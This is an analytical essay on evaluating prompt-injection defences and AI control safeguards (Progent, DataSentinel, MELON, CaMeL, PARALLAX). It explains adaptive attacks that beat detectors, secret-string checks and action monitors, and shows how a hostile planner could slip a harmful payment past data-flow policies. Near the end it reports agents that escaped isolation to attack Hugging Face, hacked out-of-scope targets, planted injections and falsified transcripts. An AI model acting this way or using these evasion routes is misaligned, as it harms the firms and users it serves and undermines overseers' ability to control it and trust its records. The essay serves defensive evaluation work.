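The best counter-example so far is a deterministic policy check. *Progent* (2025) describes a defence, also called Progent, in which a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tool calls to allow, and ordinary code enforces those rules on every call. The model can revise the rules as the agent works, which is necessary when details such as account numbers come from invoices the agent reads. Injected text may be unable to change how the code enforces the rules, but it could influence the model that revises them, because that model reads outside text.

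*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a test of Progent by LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents. LaunchSafe used the banking, messaging and office parts of AgentDojo, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both acting as the agent and writing Progent's rules. Its researchers then wrote an attack specifically for Progent that presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, hoping the rule-writer would allow it. They ran everything three times.

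| Share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average success rate to about a sixth, and the attack designed to beat it did no better than the ordinary one. This was not true of Spotlighting or MetaSecAlign. Progent's result also makes sense, because an attacker only has to fool a classifier to beat a detector, but to beat Progent they must either get the rules changed or do the damage with calls that the rules already allow. Progent's developers had earlier attacked their own rule-writer, using the much stronger GPT-4o, and LaunchSafe reports that they too saw success rates between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%.

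The LaunchSafe test is still weak evidence, as its researchers say. A weak agent is hard to attack for reasons unrelated to the defence. In the office tasks, Qwen2.5-7B never carried out the planted instruction, even with Progent switched off. In the one run the researchers describe, it read the text, ignored it and answered the user's question. Those tasks are therefore no evidence about Progent, and without them the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. A stronger agent might follow more planted instructions, or find a way to do harm with permitted calls that a weak one would miss.

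The single attack template is a bigger problem. An attacker who moves second can always reuse the fixed attack, so a competent one should do at least as well as its 4.2%. The adaptive attack reached only 2.6%, so it was the weaker of the two. LaunchSafe's explanation is that the polite wording meant to disguise the attack from the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. Trying the template on an undefended agent would have tested this, but the study has no such condition. Nobody revised the template after seeing it fail either, so the study carried out only one step of the loop used in the twelve-defence study.

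The sample was also small. The banking part had 8 user tasks and 9 attacker's goals, or 72 scenarios, so the rise from 1.9% to 3.7% amounts to about one extra success. Repeating the runs shows that the result is stable for those 72 scenarios, but not that it would hold for others. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

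Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a rival policy check, ran Progent with hand-written rules and saw no successful attack. However, using hand-written rules removes the rule-writer, which was the part LaunchSafe had targeted. The paper does offer a neat way around the weak-agent problem. It tests its own check by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as though the model had already complied, an idea familiar from control evaluations.

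Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied a different problem, in which users try to talk a model into revealing secrets from its developer's instructions. Each of the five defences that relied on a model broke within 300 rounds of ten attacks, while set-ups with a fixed-rule output filter recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is limited evidence for fixed-rule checks, because the filter and the scoring both looked only for text repeated from the instructions. A reply that gave the secret away in altered form would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

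Few adaptive tests of policy-based monitors have been published. *guardscope* (2026) calls the LaunchSafe study the only one, which is a slight exaggeration, since Progent's developers had done their own and Ma and colleagues attack Progent, among other defences, with an automated optimiser. Policy checks are probably harder to beat than detectors, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### Whether the attackers had it too easy

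The developer of a broken defence could fairly object that the test attackers had advantages a real attacker would often lack. Zhan and colleagues' attacker could see the model's internals. The search attack in the twelve-defence study had up to 800 attempts and received each detector's confidence score after every one. An attacker who emails invoices to a firm learns at most whether the money arrived. Debenedetti and colleagues had suggested making AgentDojo's attackers more realistic by limiting the length or format of injections, but the later studies mostly gave attackers more power.

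Nasr and colleagues reply that they were asking whether a defence works, which is a separate question from how much computation it takes to break. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power so that the result would reflect the defence rather than the attacker's resources. They accept that a defence can be secure, as in cryptography, because no existing technology could finish the computation needed to break it. But they don't think a defence provides true security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

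This reply seems right for a developer who has claimed that a defence is robust. The evidence also weakens the complaint. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the search attack beat Spotlighting in nearly every scenario, with a median of 14 queries. Geng and colleagues designed their adaptive attack to work without gradients. It used only a defence's responses, and the model that wrote the attacks had 4 billion parameters. An outsider may not need feedback from the victim either. If the firm uses a public detector and a commercial model, the outsider can set up a copy, practise on it for as long as they like, and then send the firm a single invoice containing the attack.

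The complaint is stronger for a firm deciding what to buy. Two defences can both fail this kind of test and still differ in how many attackers they would stop, and Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated ones. Their figures give a rough idea of how much a detector can slow an attacker. In the scenarios that the search attack broke on Gemini, it took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. With PIGuard, the attack also failed in 29% of scenarios. That difference might matter a good deal if each query were an email to a real accounts department. The firm would still have to weigh it against the honest tasks that PIGuard prevented, and neither 2025 study was designed to help with that decision.

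### What control evaluations could borrow

Injection defences received this scrutiny because people other than their developers could obtain and attack them. The twelve-defence study, whose contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported that a Google security product failed in 90% of scenarios. Control evaluations have no close equivalent. Usually a developer's red team attacks the developer's own safeguards, the developer includes the results in its own risk report, and nobody outside can rerun the test.

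A developer could give an outside team access to the safeguards and a realistic copy of the setting, let the team design its own attacks, and promise beforehand to publish the result whatever it is. The promise matters because almost everyone in this literature has a stake in the results. LaunchSafe sells agent security, Swept AI sells testing, and RETA's developers want RETA to work. Their results may well be right, but they would be much easier to believe if a second team with nothing to gain confirmed them.

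Publishing failures is harder in AI control than in injection research. Nasr and colleagues printed examples of attacks that worked and argued that keeping their results secret would be more dangerous, because developers would go on trusting defences that only appear robust. In control, however, the future attacker could be a model that may have read a detailed account of how a monitor failed during its training. A sensible compromise would be to publish the success rate, the component that failed, the test conditions and whether a repair survived a new attack, but to share the attack method only with people who run similar safeguards.

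Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to try breaking their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and then to help others try by releasing the code and a simple way to interact with it. A developer that cannot release its real monitor could release a simulated workplace with a stand-in monitor of similar design. If outsiders beat the stand-in, the developer would know what to test next, though this would not show that the real monitor fails.

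## What the attacker is assumed to know

A defence can do well in a test only because the attackers didn't know how it worked. Cryptographers have a rule against relying on that kind of ignorance. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. The modern form of his principle, which Claude Shannon shortened to "the enemy knows the system", is that a system should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

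A key is a small secret, such as a string of random characters, that its users can change whenever they like. The design is the rest of the system. An owner can quickly replace a stolen key, but if a thief learns the design, everyone who uses it has to build a different system. Designs are also hard to keep secret, because staff change jobs and anyone can buy a commercial product and take it apart. The principle therefore allows secrets, as long as they are easy to replace.

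Most injection defences have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. The weights of the firm's detector and the wording of its warnings are both part of the design. The supplier list doesn't need to be secret, because an outsider who has read it still can't get paid unless one of the listed accounts is theirs.

### Access to the model and knowledge of the defence

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. With full ("white-box") access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can see its internal states and compute gradients. At the middle level, the attacker can send the model any input and see the score it gives each possible output. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output, such as the text of a reply.

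These levels describe access to the model, which is separate from knowledge of the defence. The attacker assumed by He and colleagues knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, but can only plant text and watch what the agent does. This attacker is roughly like an outsider who has read the detector's manual and can email invoices to the firm. In the opposite case, some of the attacks tested in *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used full access to the application's model but took no account of the detector in front of it.

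Researchers often report what access an attacker has but not what the attacker knows. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that attacked AI agents. Its summary table has columns for the type of attacker and for whether the study tested a defence, but none for whether the attacker knew about that defence.

Granting the attacker full knowledge in the threat model has no effect unless the attack uses it. He and colleagues give their static attacker the same knowledge, but the attacker can't use it because the attacks are AgentDojo's ready-made templates.

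### DataSentinel's secret string

Two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke rely on a secret, so they are a good test of the principle. One of them, DataSentinel, uses a language model as bait to detect injected instructions. The defender picks a random string of seven characters and tells the bait model to repeat it while ignoring the suspect document that follows. If the string is missing from the reply, something in the document has probably distracted the model, and DataSentinel flags the document. Liu and colleagues trained the bait model to be unusually easy to distract so that planted instructions would be easier to detect.

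The developers followed Kerckhoffs's principle closely. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the application and the bait model and knew the request template. Only the string was secret, which they justified by comparing it to a cryptographic key. They also tried three adaptive attacks, one of which optimised the planted text against randomly chosen substitute strings. The detector missed at most 6% of the doctored documents for every user task except sentiment analysis, where the model judges whether a text is positive or negative. When the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis, the detector missed 87%. In that case the attacker only needs to plant text that produces the wrong answer, not a new instruction.

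Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack DataSentinel on two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The user asked for one task and the attacker tried to make the model do the other. Whichever task the attacker chose, the model did it with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the attack evaded the detector every time. The 80% is accuracy on the attacker's task, so it isn't comparable with the attack success rates in the previous section. The attack printed in the paper redefines the user's task so that the attacker's task looks like part of it.

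Their attacking model received the method section of the DataSentinel paper, and its score after each attempt depended partly on how close the bait model came to producing the secret string. Liu and colleagues' threat model doesn't allow that feedback. But the feedback probably matters less than it seems to, because an attacker with a copy of the bait model can choose their own string and practise with it. The printed attack also doesn't refer to a particular string.

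*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) gives a more basic reason why such detectors fail. The bait model has to read the secret string and the suspect document in the same prompt, so an attacker who doesn't know the string can still use text in the document to influence what the model does with it. Liu and colleagues had tried a handwritten attack based on a similar idea, but their detector caught it nearly every time, which made the weakness easy to underestimate.

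DataSentinel's string is therefore easy to replace, as a cipher's key should be, but replacing it doesn't help against an attack that works with any string. A key protects a message because the cipher is hard to break without it, whereas an attacker can succeed against DataSentinel without learning the string.

### MELON's second run

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) depends on a secret in a less obvious way. The defence runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. It then compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the assistant still tries to pay the outsider's account when the employee's request to pay the invoices is hidden, the instruction must have come from an invoice, so MELON stops the agent.

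Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker can only alter outside material and cannot see the inputs or outputs of the agent's model. They don't specify whether the attacker knows the defence, MELON, is in use. They tested MELON against four fixed attack templates, which succeeded on average in 1.27% of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 28.5% without a defence.

Nasr and colleagues ran their search attack on the same model twice. In one run the attacker had no explicit knowledge of the defence, and in the other it had full knowledge of the paper and the code.

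| Attack on Llama-3.3-70B, share of scenarios in which it succeeded | No defence | MELON |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed template | 35% | 23% |
| Search attack, attacker doesn't know the defence | 100% | 76% |
| Search attack, attacker knows the defence | not applicable | 95% |

MELON stopped the uninformed attacker in about 19 of 80 scenarios and the informed one in about 4, so roughly four fifths of its protection against this attack depended on the attacker's ignorance. These are single runs, but a gap of 15 scenarios is probably too large to be luck. In the informed attacker's run, which had a 95% success rate, the median number of queries per success was 13, against 14 on the undefended model, so MELON hardly slowed that attacker.

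The uninformed attacker had sometimes found wordings by chance that worked only in the real run. The informed attacker quickly learned to write them on purpose, using instructions that depended on which task the agent was doing.

The firm could easily treat the neutral request as a key and keep changing it. Zhu and colleagues tried five wordings, and the success rate of their strongest fixed attack on GPT-4o stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. But the informed attacker exploited a part of the design that doesn't depend on the wording, the second run without the user's request. One of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues print distinguishes the user's task from all others, so a new wording would be unlikely to stop it.

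The same problem undermines a mathematical guarantee that Zhu and colleagues offer for an extended version of MELON with *n* neutral requests. It flags an action if the average similarity between the real run and the *n* hidden-request runs exceeds a threshold θ. If the expected similarity during an attack is μ, and μ is greater than θ, then

$$\Pr(\text{attack missed}) \le e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

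With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, the formula gives at most a 0.03% chance of a miss. The paper prints a slightly lower figure. But μ depends on the planted text, which the attacker writes. An attacker who knows the design can look for wording that brings μ below θ. If this succeeds, the guarantee no longer applies, and adding more neutral requests makes a miss more likely, because the average tends to be closer to μ.

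### Why control evaluators assume an informed agent

Control evaluators generally let the red team study the safeguards too. Injection researchers do so because they have to allow for many possible outsiders, some of whom may have read about the defence, while control evaluators do so because the one attacker they have in mind, the assistant itself, could have learned about its safeguards in ordinary ways. Its training data may include public papers and company reports about monitoring. It may also come across its own safeguards at work, for instance if an engineer asks it to fix a fault in the monitor's code or, as at Anthropic, to test the company's containment. A model doesn't normally remember one session in the next, but it may keep notes, and its developer may train a later model on records of its work.

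It is simpler and safer to assume that the assistant knows the monitor's design than to try to establish what it knows. A developer could in principle investigate the assistant's knowledge and test against that. It could search the training data for descriptions of the monitor and keep the documentation away from the assistant. But it is hard to establish that a model doesn't know something, especially if the model is assumed to be hostile and might hide what it knows. Baek and colleagues include among the threats to oversight that agents may behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring or evaluating them.

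A control system can still use a key, as long as the assistant never reads it. Suppose a person checks one payment in twenty, and the bank's software picks which ones at random after the assistant has written the tool call. The assistant can know this procedure and still not know whether the next payment will be checked. A 5% chance of a check is weak protection against a single theft, but it doesn't become weaker when the assistant learns about it. DataSentinel's string is different because it is in the bait model's context along with the attacker's text.

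### Whether full knowledge is the right default

There is a reasonable case against assuming that every attacker is fully informed. Most people who send a firm doctored invoices have probably never heard of its detector. If the firm rejects every measure that an expert with the source code could beat, it may reject some cheap ones that would stop most of these people. DataSentinel, for example, puts the cost of training its bait model at $0.90 of rented computing, and its check added about 10% to processing time. MELON is harder to defend on these grounds because it roughly doubles the number of model calls.

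Participants in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran didn't know that any defences were in use, so their results offer some evidence about uninformed attackers. The organisers set the same scenario with and without MELON on six model configurations. On Gemini-2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The success rate was also lower with MELON on four of the other five configurations, and slightly higher on the last. This suggests that MELON is a serious obstacle to people who don't know about it.

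However, the contest's attack success rate was higher with the PromptGuard detector than without it on five of six configurations, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini-2.5 Flash. A detector can hardly help an attacker, so the difference presumably reflects who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried. These factors could also have affected the MELON figures.

A more serious weakness in the case for the uninformed attacker is that nobody can say how long attackers will stay uninformed. Both defences are described in published papers, and an informed attacker can pass a working text to people who don't understand it. A firm that buys protection based on secrecy would need some idea of when the secret will come out, which a test can't provide.

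The best solution is to report results at both levels of knowledge, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence's design and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Reporting only the higher figure would conceal that secrecy gave some protection, and reporting only the lower one would conceal how little protection remains once the design is known. With both, the firm can decide how much to rely on the lower figure. If the two are close, as they should be for a supplier list, the firm doesn't have to worry about leaks.

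The lower figure still isn't an estimate of the risk from casual outsiders, because the uninformed attacker in the MELON test kept the search attack's many attempts and detailed feedback. Changing only the attacker's knowledge is the right way to measure what secrecy contributes, but to estimate the risk from casual outsiders, a tester would also have to reduce the attacker's access.

### Briefing the red team

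Injection researchers could tell the red team everything, as control evaluators do. Nasr and colleagues recommend this to industry labs, although their own contest didn't do it. It requires little beyond writing a clear description of the defence, and it should make failed attacks more informative, since nobody can attribute them to the attackers' ignorance. Testers who want to compare the same people's results with and without the description need to run the uninformed test first, because people can't forget what they've been told. If the attacker is a model, testers can start a fresh session without the description.

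Control evaluators could apply the same graded levels of access to the monitor. One red team might receive a full copy of it, another might see only its suspicion score after each attempt, and a third might learn only whether a payment went through. All three could know the design. If the third team did nearly as well as the first, the developer would learn that keeping the monitor's weights and scores secret adds little protection. If it did much worse, the developer would have a reason to guard them and to state in the safety case that the result depends on the assistant never seeing them.

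## Which parts of the system the attacker controls

The largest difference between the two fields' worst cases is how much of the system the attacker controls. In prompt-injection tests, the attacker is an outsider who may know every detail of the safeguards but can only write text for the assistant to read, such as an invoice, and hope that the assistant misreads it. In AI control evaluations, the attacker is the assistant itself, which writes the tool calls.

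*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* sets out the threat model that is now standard for prompt injection. The attacker writes at least one of the texts the agent reads, but doesn't control the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules. The developer's instructions and the user's request count as trusted, and the model's intentions hardly come up.

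In control evaluations, the attacker controls the agent's choices. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes the same assumption about agents that run on a personal computer. Its design treats the whole agent as untrusted, whatever its safety training, and trusts only a separate program that checks each proposed action and carries it out.

To put this in symbols, let S(d, x, y) be the attack success rate against defence d when the outside text is x and the agent behaves according to y. Write x₀ for ordinary invoices and y₀ for an honest agent. An injection test varies x and keeps y₀, while a control test varies y and keeps x₀. If both can vary, then

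$$\max_{x,\,y} S(d,x,y)\ \ge\ \max\Big(\max_{x} S(d,x,y_0),\ \max_{y} S(d,x_0,y)\Big)$$

A firm that has separately measured the risk from hostile invoices and the risk from a hostile assistant still doesn't know the risk when a hostile assistant reads hostile invoices.

### The same safeguards under both attackers

The table applies each family of safeguard to the invoice example. It divides policy checks into two groups because only some of them depend on who the attacker is.

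| Safeguard | An outsider writes the invoice | The assistant is hostile | Does the protection survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to ignore planted instructions | The assistant is less likely to obey, though adaptive attackers often succeed | No effect, because the attacker controls the trained model | No |
| Detector that screens invoices | Can catch the planted text, with some false alarms | Finds nothing, because the invoices are genuine | No |
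| Monitor that reviews actions | Can stop an odd payment, unless the invoice misleads the monitor too | Can stop an odd payment, but the assistant can make the payment look normal | Partly |
| Policy check on the value, such as a supplier list | Blocks accounts that aren't on the list | Blocks the same accounts, if the assistant can't edit the list | Yes |
| Policy check on where a value came from, or on what the agent has read | Blocks actions that outside text could have influenced | May allow harmful actions that the assistant thought of itself | Often not |

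The supplier list still works because the check depends only on the payment. Fokou makes the same point about deleting files, arguing that a check on the action gives the same result whether an outsider tricked the model, the model has bad aims, or it misunderstood the user.

Even so, the list covers only one kind of theft, and it wouldn't stop the assistant from paying a real supplier twice. Its protection also depends on who maintains it. If the firm lets the assistant add new suppliers to save time, a hostile assistant can add any account it likes. Progent has a similar weakness, because a hostile rule-writing model could write a bad rule itself, while an outsider would have to trick the model into writing one.

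*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains an exact example of a check on what the agent has read. The agent holds a set of tools, C, and the check allows a request only if the tool is in C. When the agent reads untrusted text, the check removes a fixed set of tools R:

$$C \;\leftarrow\; C \setminus R$$

The paper applies this to an agent that summarises email and can also fetch web addresses, which is risky because an address can carry private data out. The agent loses the fetching tool as soon as it reads an email, so a planted instruction to fetch something fails however the attacker words it. But a hostile agent could fetch an address before opening any email. The check would work as written but would not prevent this, because it responds to outside text and the harmful idea came from the agent itself.

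### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a much more elaborate defence based on where data came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads.

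Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice. The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
invoice = read_latest_invoice()
details = ask_reader("Find the account and amount", invoice)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software outside both models, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the invoice to the reading model, which has no tools. That model returns an account number and an amount, and the interpreter stores them without passing them to the planner.

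The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Values inherit the labels of whatever they came from, so the interpreter labels the account number as coming from an outside email. Before every tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the employee to approve a doubtful call.

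The outsider can attack this system in two ways, and CaMeL has a separate defence against each. If the planted text tells the assistant to make an extra payment, the assistant doesn't make it, because the planner finished the program before anyone opened the invoice. Outside text may affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

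If the planted text instead gets the reading model to return the outsider's account number, the program runs as planned and pays the wrong person. Labels and policies are meant to prevent this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that if an email policy requires a message's subject and body to have trusted labels, nothing untrusted can have affected those parts of any message the agent sends.

A strict policy of this kind doesn't suit invoices, however. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give this rule for payments:

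$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

AG means "at every step of every possible run", and a value is tainted if it derives from untrusted text. In the invoice example, both the recipient and the amount come from an outside email, so the rule would refuse every payment, including legitimate ones. The firm would have to make an exception for accounts on its supplier list or ask the employee each time. Willison is uneasy about both, because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who are constantly asked for approval tend to start approving everything.

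### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input, because it has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and make extra calls to the reading model.

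A loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. But AgentDojo may not capture the full loss. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that designs that plan before reading give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. For example, people would like to ask an assistant to "deal with whatever is in the inbox", but it can't fully plan that task before it opens the inbox.

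Some attacks also remain possible. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, which leak information through the program's behaviour rather than its outputs. *SoK* (2026) adds that an attacker may combine several data flows that the policies permit individually. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) considers attackers who guess the likely plan and then show the reading model false information to steer the agent.

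The user's request can also be a weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of CaMeL's main gaps, and an employee could easily paste an outsider's text into a request without reading it closely. When several agents work together, an outsider's text can enter a request without any mistake by a person. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database that one of them read. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to an agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent private data to an outside address.

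The Frontier Model Forum says that with CaMeL "untrusted data cannot silently hijack commands", because the system always tracks where each piece of data came from. That is roughly true within one agent, but in this experiment this record was lost when one agent wrote to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% matters because an attacker who chooses attacks after seeing the defence would concentrate on those cases.

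### Which guarantee needs an honest planner

All these results assume that the planner is trying to do what the employee asked. For example, CaMeLoT, which adds checks to CaMeL and shares its threat model, labels any value that the planner writes directly into the program as trusted. That is reasonable in injection research, because the planner has seen nothing an outsider wrote.

A hostile planner could write its own account number into the third line of the program. The payment rule above would allow the payment, since nothing in it came from an outside email. The same rule would block the payment in the legitimate program, which takes the account number from a genuine invoice. Control-flow integrity doesn't help either, because the plan itself is the attack and the interpreter would carry it out as written.

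Several parts of the design still work. Every action goes through the interpreter, so a policy that compares the account number with the supplier list would stop the payment whoever wrote the number. Nikolaou and colleagues point out more generally that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt. A hostile reading model also adds no new risk, because it can only return false values and the design already assumes an outsider could take it over completely. But the tests in *ToolFence* and those by Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for planning and reading, and a firm that does this can't sensibly distrust the model in only one of those roles.

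Control researchers could adapt CaMeL by giving the planner's own values a separate label. The policy could then require that any account number with that label also appear in the employee's request or the firm's records. Nikolaou and colleagues say developers can change their labelling scheme, so this may not take much work.

CaMeL also produces a complete plan before acting, which gives a monitor something short and definite to review. CaMeLoT checks the plan against rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before cutting a computer off from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of how it fails and tries again. This feedback helps an honest planner, but it could also help a hostile one get a harmful plan past the check. Anyone using the method for control should probably treat a rejected plan as a reason to examine the planner more closely.

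### Feeding harmful actions straight to the safeguard

Safeguards meant to work against a dishonest model are hard to test with an honest one. When Fokou tested PARALLAX, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused to propose any of the harmful actions, with or without the safeguard. The attack success rate was 0% in every condition, so the test could not show what the safeguard contributed.

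Fokou therefore removed the model from the test. In assume-compromise testing, a program sends harmful tool calls directly to the safeguard, as though the agent had already decided to make them. The safeguard first applies fixed rules, then uses a list of suspicious patterns together with a trained classifier, then consults a separate language model, and finally asks a person, though not every action goes through all the layers.

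The test used 280 harmful calls and, to measure false alarms, 50 legitimate ones. Fokou ran the test with two settings. The default setting skips the classifier for seven kinds of action that the classifier tends to flag wrongly, including sending email and writing files.

| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

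The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms. It was trained on injection texts and often mistook ordinary emails and files for attacks, so a good input detector doesn't automatically make a good monitor of an agent's actions. The perfect score at maximum security is also less impressive because the same setting blocks more than a third of normal work. The 0% false-alarm rate is uncertain too, because with only 50 trials the true rate could be nearly 6%.

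A more serious problem is that the 98.9% mostly measures how well the safeguard blocks calls its designer had already seen. Early runs revealed gaps in the rules, so Fokou added more rules and 17 patterns before producing the reported results. No independent team tried to beat the repaired version.

The calls also followed a script. When the safeguard blocked one, the program recorded the result and moved on to the next, whereas a hostile assistant might have tried to cause the same harm another way. Assume-compromise testing gives the attacker all the access of a hostile agent but, like a static test, doesn't let it adapt. Of the 280 calls, the fixed rules stopped only 43, the patterns and classifier stopped 163, and the language model stopped 73. An attacker who can revise a call has the most to gain against the patterns, the classifier and the language model.

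The scripted test is still a good first test, since it is cheap and doesn't depend on how easily the current model is fooled or how well it behaves. Injection researchers could use it on any defence that checks actions, as *Bounded Agents* did for its own policy check. If the safeguard fails against the script, the developer can fix it before paying for a red team. The red team could then take the script's place, read the rules, and choose each call after seeing the result of the last one.

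### Agents that left their assigned scope

Incidents in 2026 make it harder for injection researchers to justify trusting the model on the grounds that a hostile assistant is hypothetical. The incidents don't show that agents are commonly hostile to their users.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during a hacking test found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider had tricked them into it. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test would score them, and they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

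METR, an independent evaluator, spent only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts, though it says these agents are often unreliable. The exact counts may therefore be inaccurate, but the basic finding doesn't depend on them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident in August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions in which two models tried to compromise real people or organisations during AISI's tests. OpenAI said the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. Willison found the result unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and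 new". The UK government had said, when describing AISI's first report on AI trends, that no model in the institute's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

In a further AISI evaluation published in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

In both real incidents, people had told the agents to hack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an assistant that pays invoices would steal. There is also evidence for trusting models. The three models in Fokou's preliminary runs refused every harmful request, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

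The assumption that the planner is honest therefore needs evidence from the setting where the firm will use it. Injection researchers can keep making this assumption, because otherwise they couldn't isolate the effect of planted text, but they should state it beside any claim that a design is secure. AISI has drawn a similar conclusion about its own work. IT Brief UK reports that the institute is reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on whether a model probes its limits.

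### When the assistant and the text are both hostile

The two attackers can also appear together. The firm might have a hostile assistant and also receive a doctored invoice, or the assistant might write hostile text itself. Axios reports that the models in AISI's tests planted prompt injections. The agents in METR's investigation gave each other assignments, so some acted on text that other misbehaving agents had written.

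The monitor is the most exposed part of the system in this case. If it is a language model, planted text can fool it just as it can fool the assistant. It may read both the invoice, which an outsider wrote, and the tool call, which the assistant wrote. A control test with clean invoices covers only attacks through the tool call, while an injection test covers attacks through the invoice but uses an assistant that isn't trying to get a bad payment approved.

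PARALLAX limits this exposure by showing its reviewing model only the action's type and contents, not the conversation or the user's request. The reviewer must also repeat a secret string, and the safeguard blocks the action if the string is missing. As with DataSentinel's string, though, an attacker may not need to know it, because planted text could change the reviewer's verdict without stopping the reviewer from repeating the string.

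Showing the reviewer less can also make its judgements worse. The three harmful calls that got through PARALLAX's default setting were all ambiguous actions that the reviewer misjudged, and Fokou attributes this to the missing context. A reviewer that sees only "pay £4,000 to this account" can't tell whether the firm owes the money. If it sees the invoice, it can judge better, but it also reads whatever the outsider put there.

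CaMeL suggests a compromise. A separate model without tools could read the invoice and return only an amount, a date and an account number, in a fixed format. Ordinary code could compare the account with the supplier list and give the monitor the result. The extracted values could still be false, but they would leave almost no room for an instruction to the monitor. The monitor would not see useful details that don't fit the format, such as an odd explanation for a change of bank account.

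If a monitor relies on a record of the assistant's actions, that record should come from software the assistant can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

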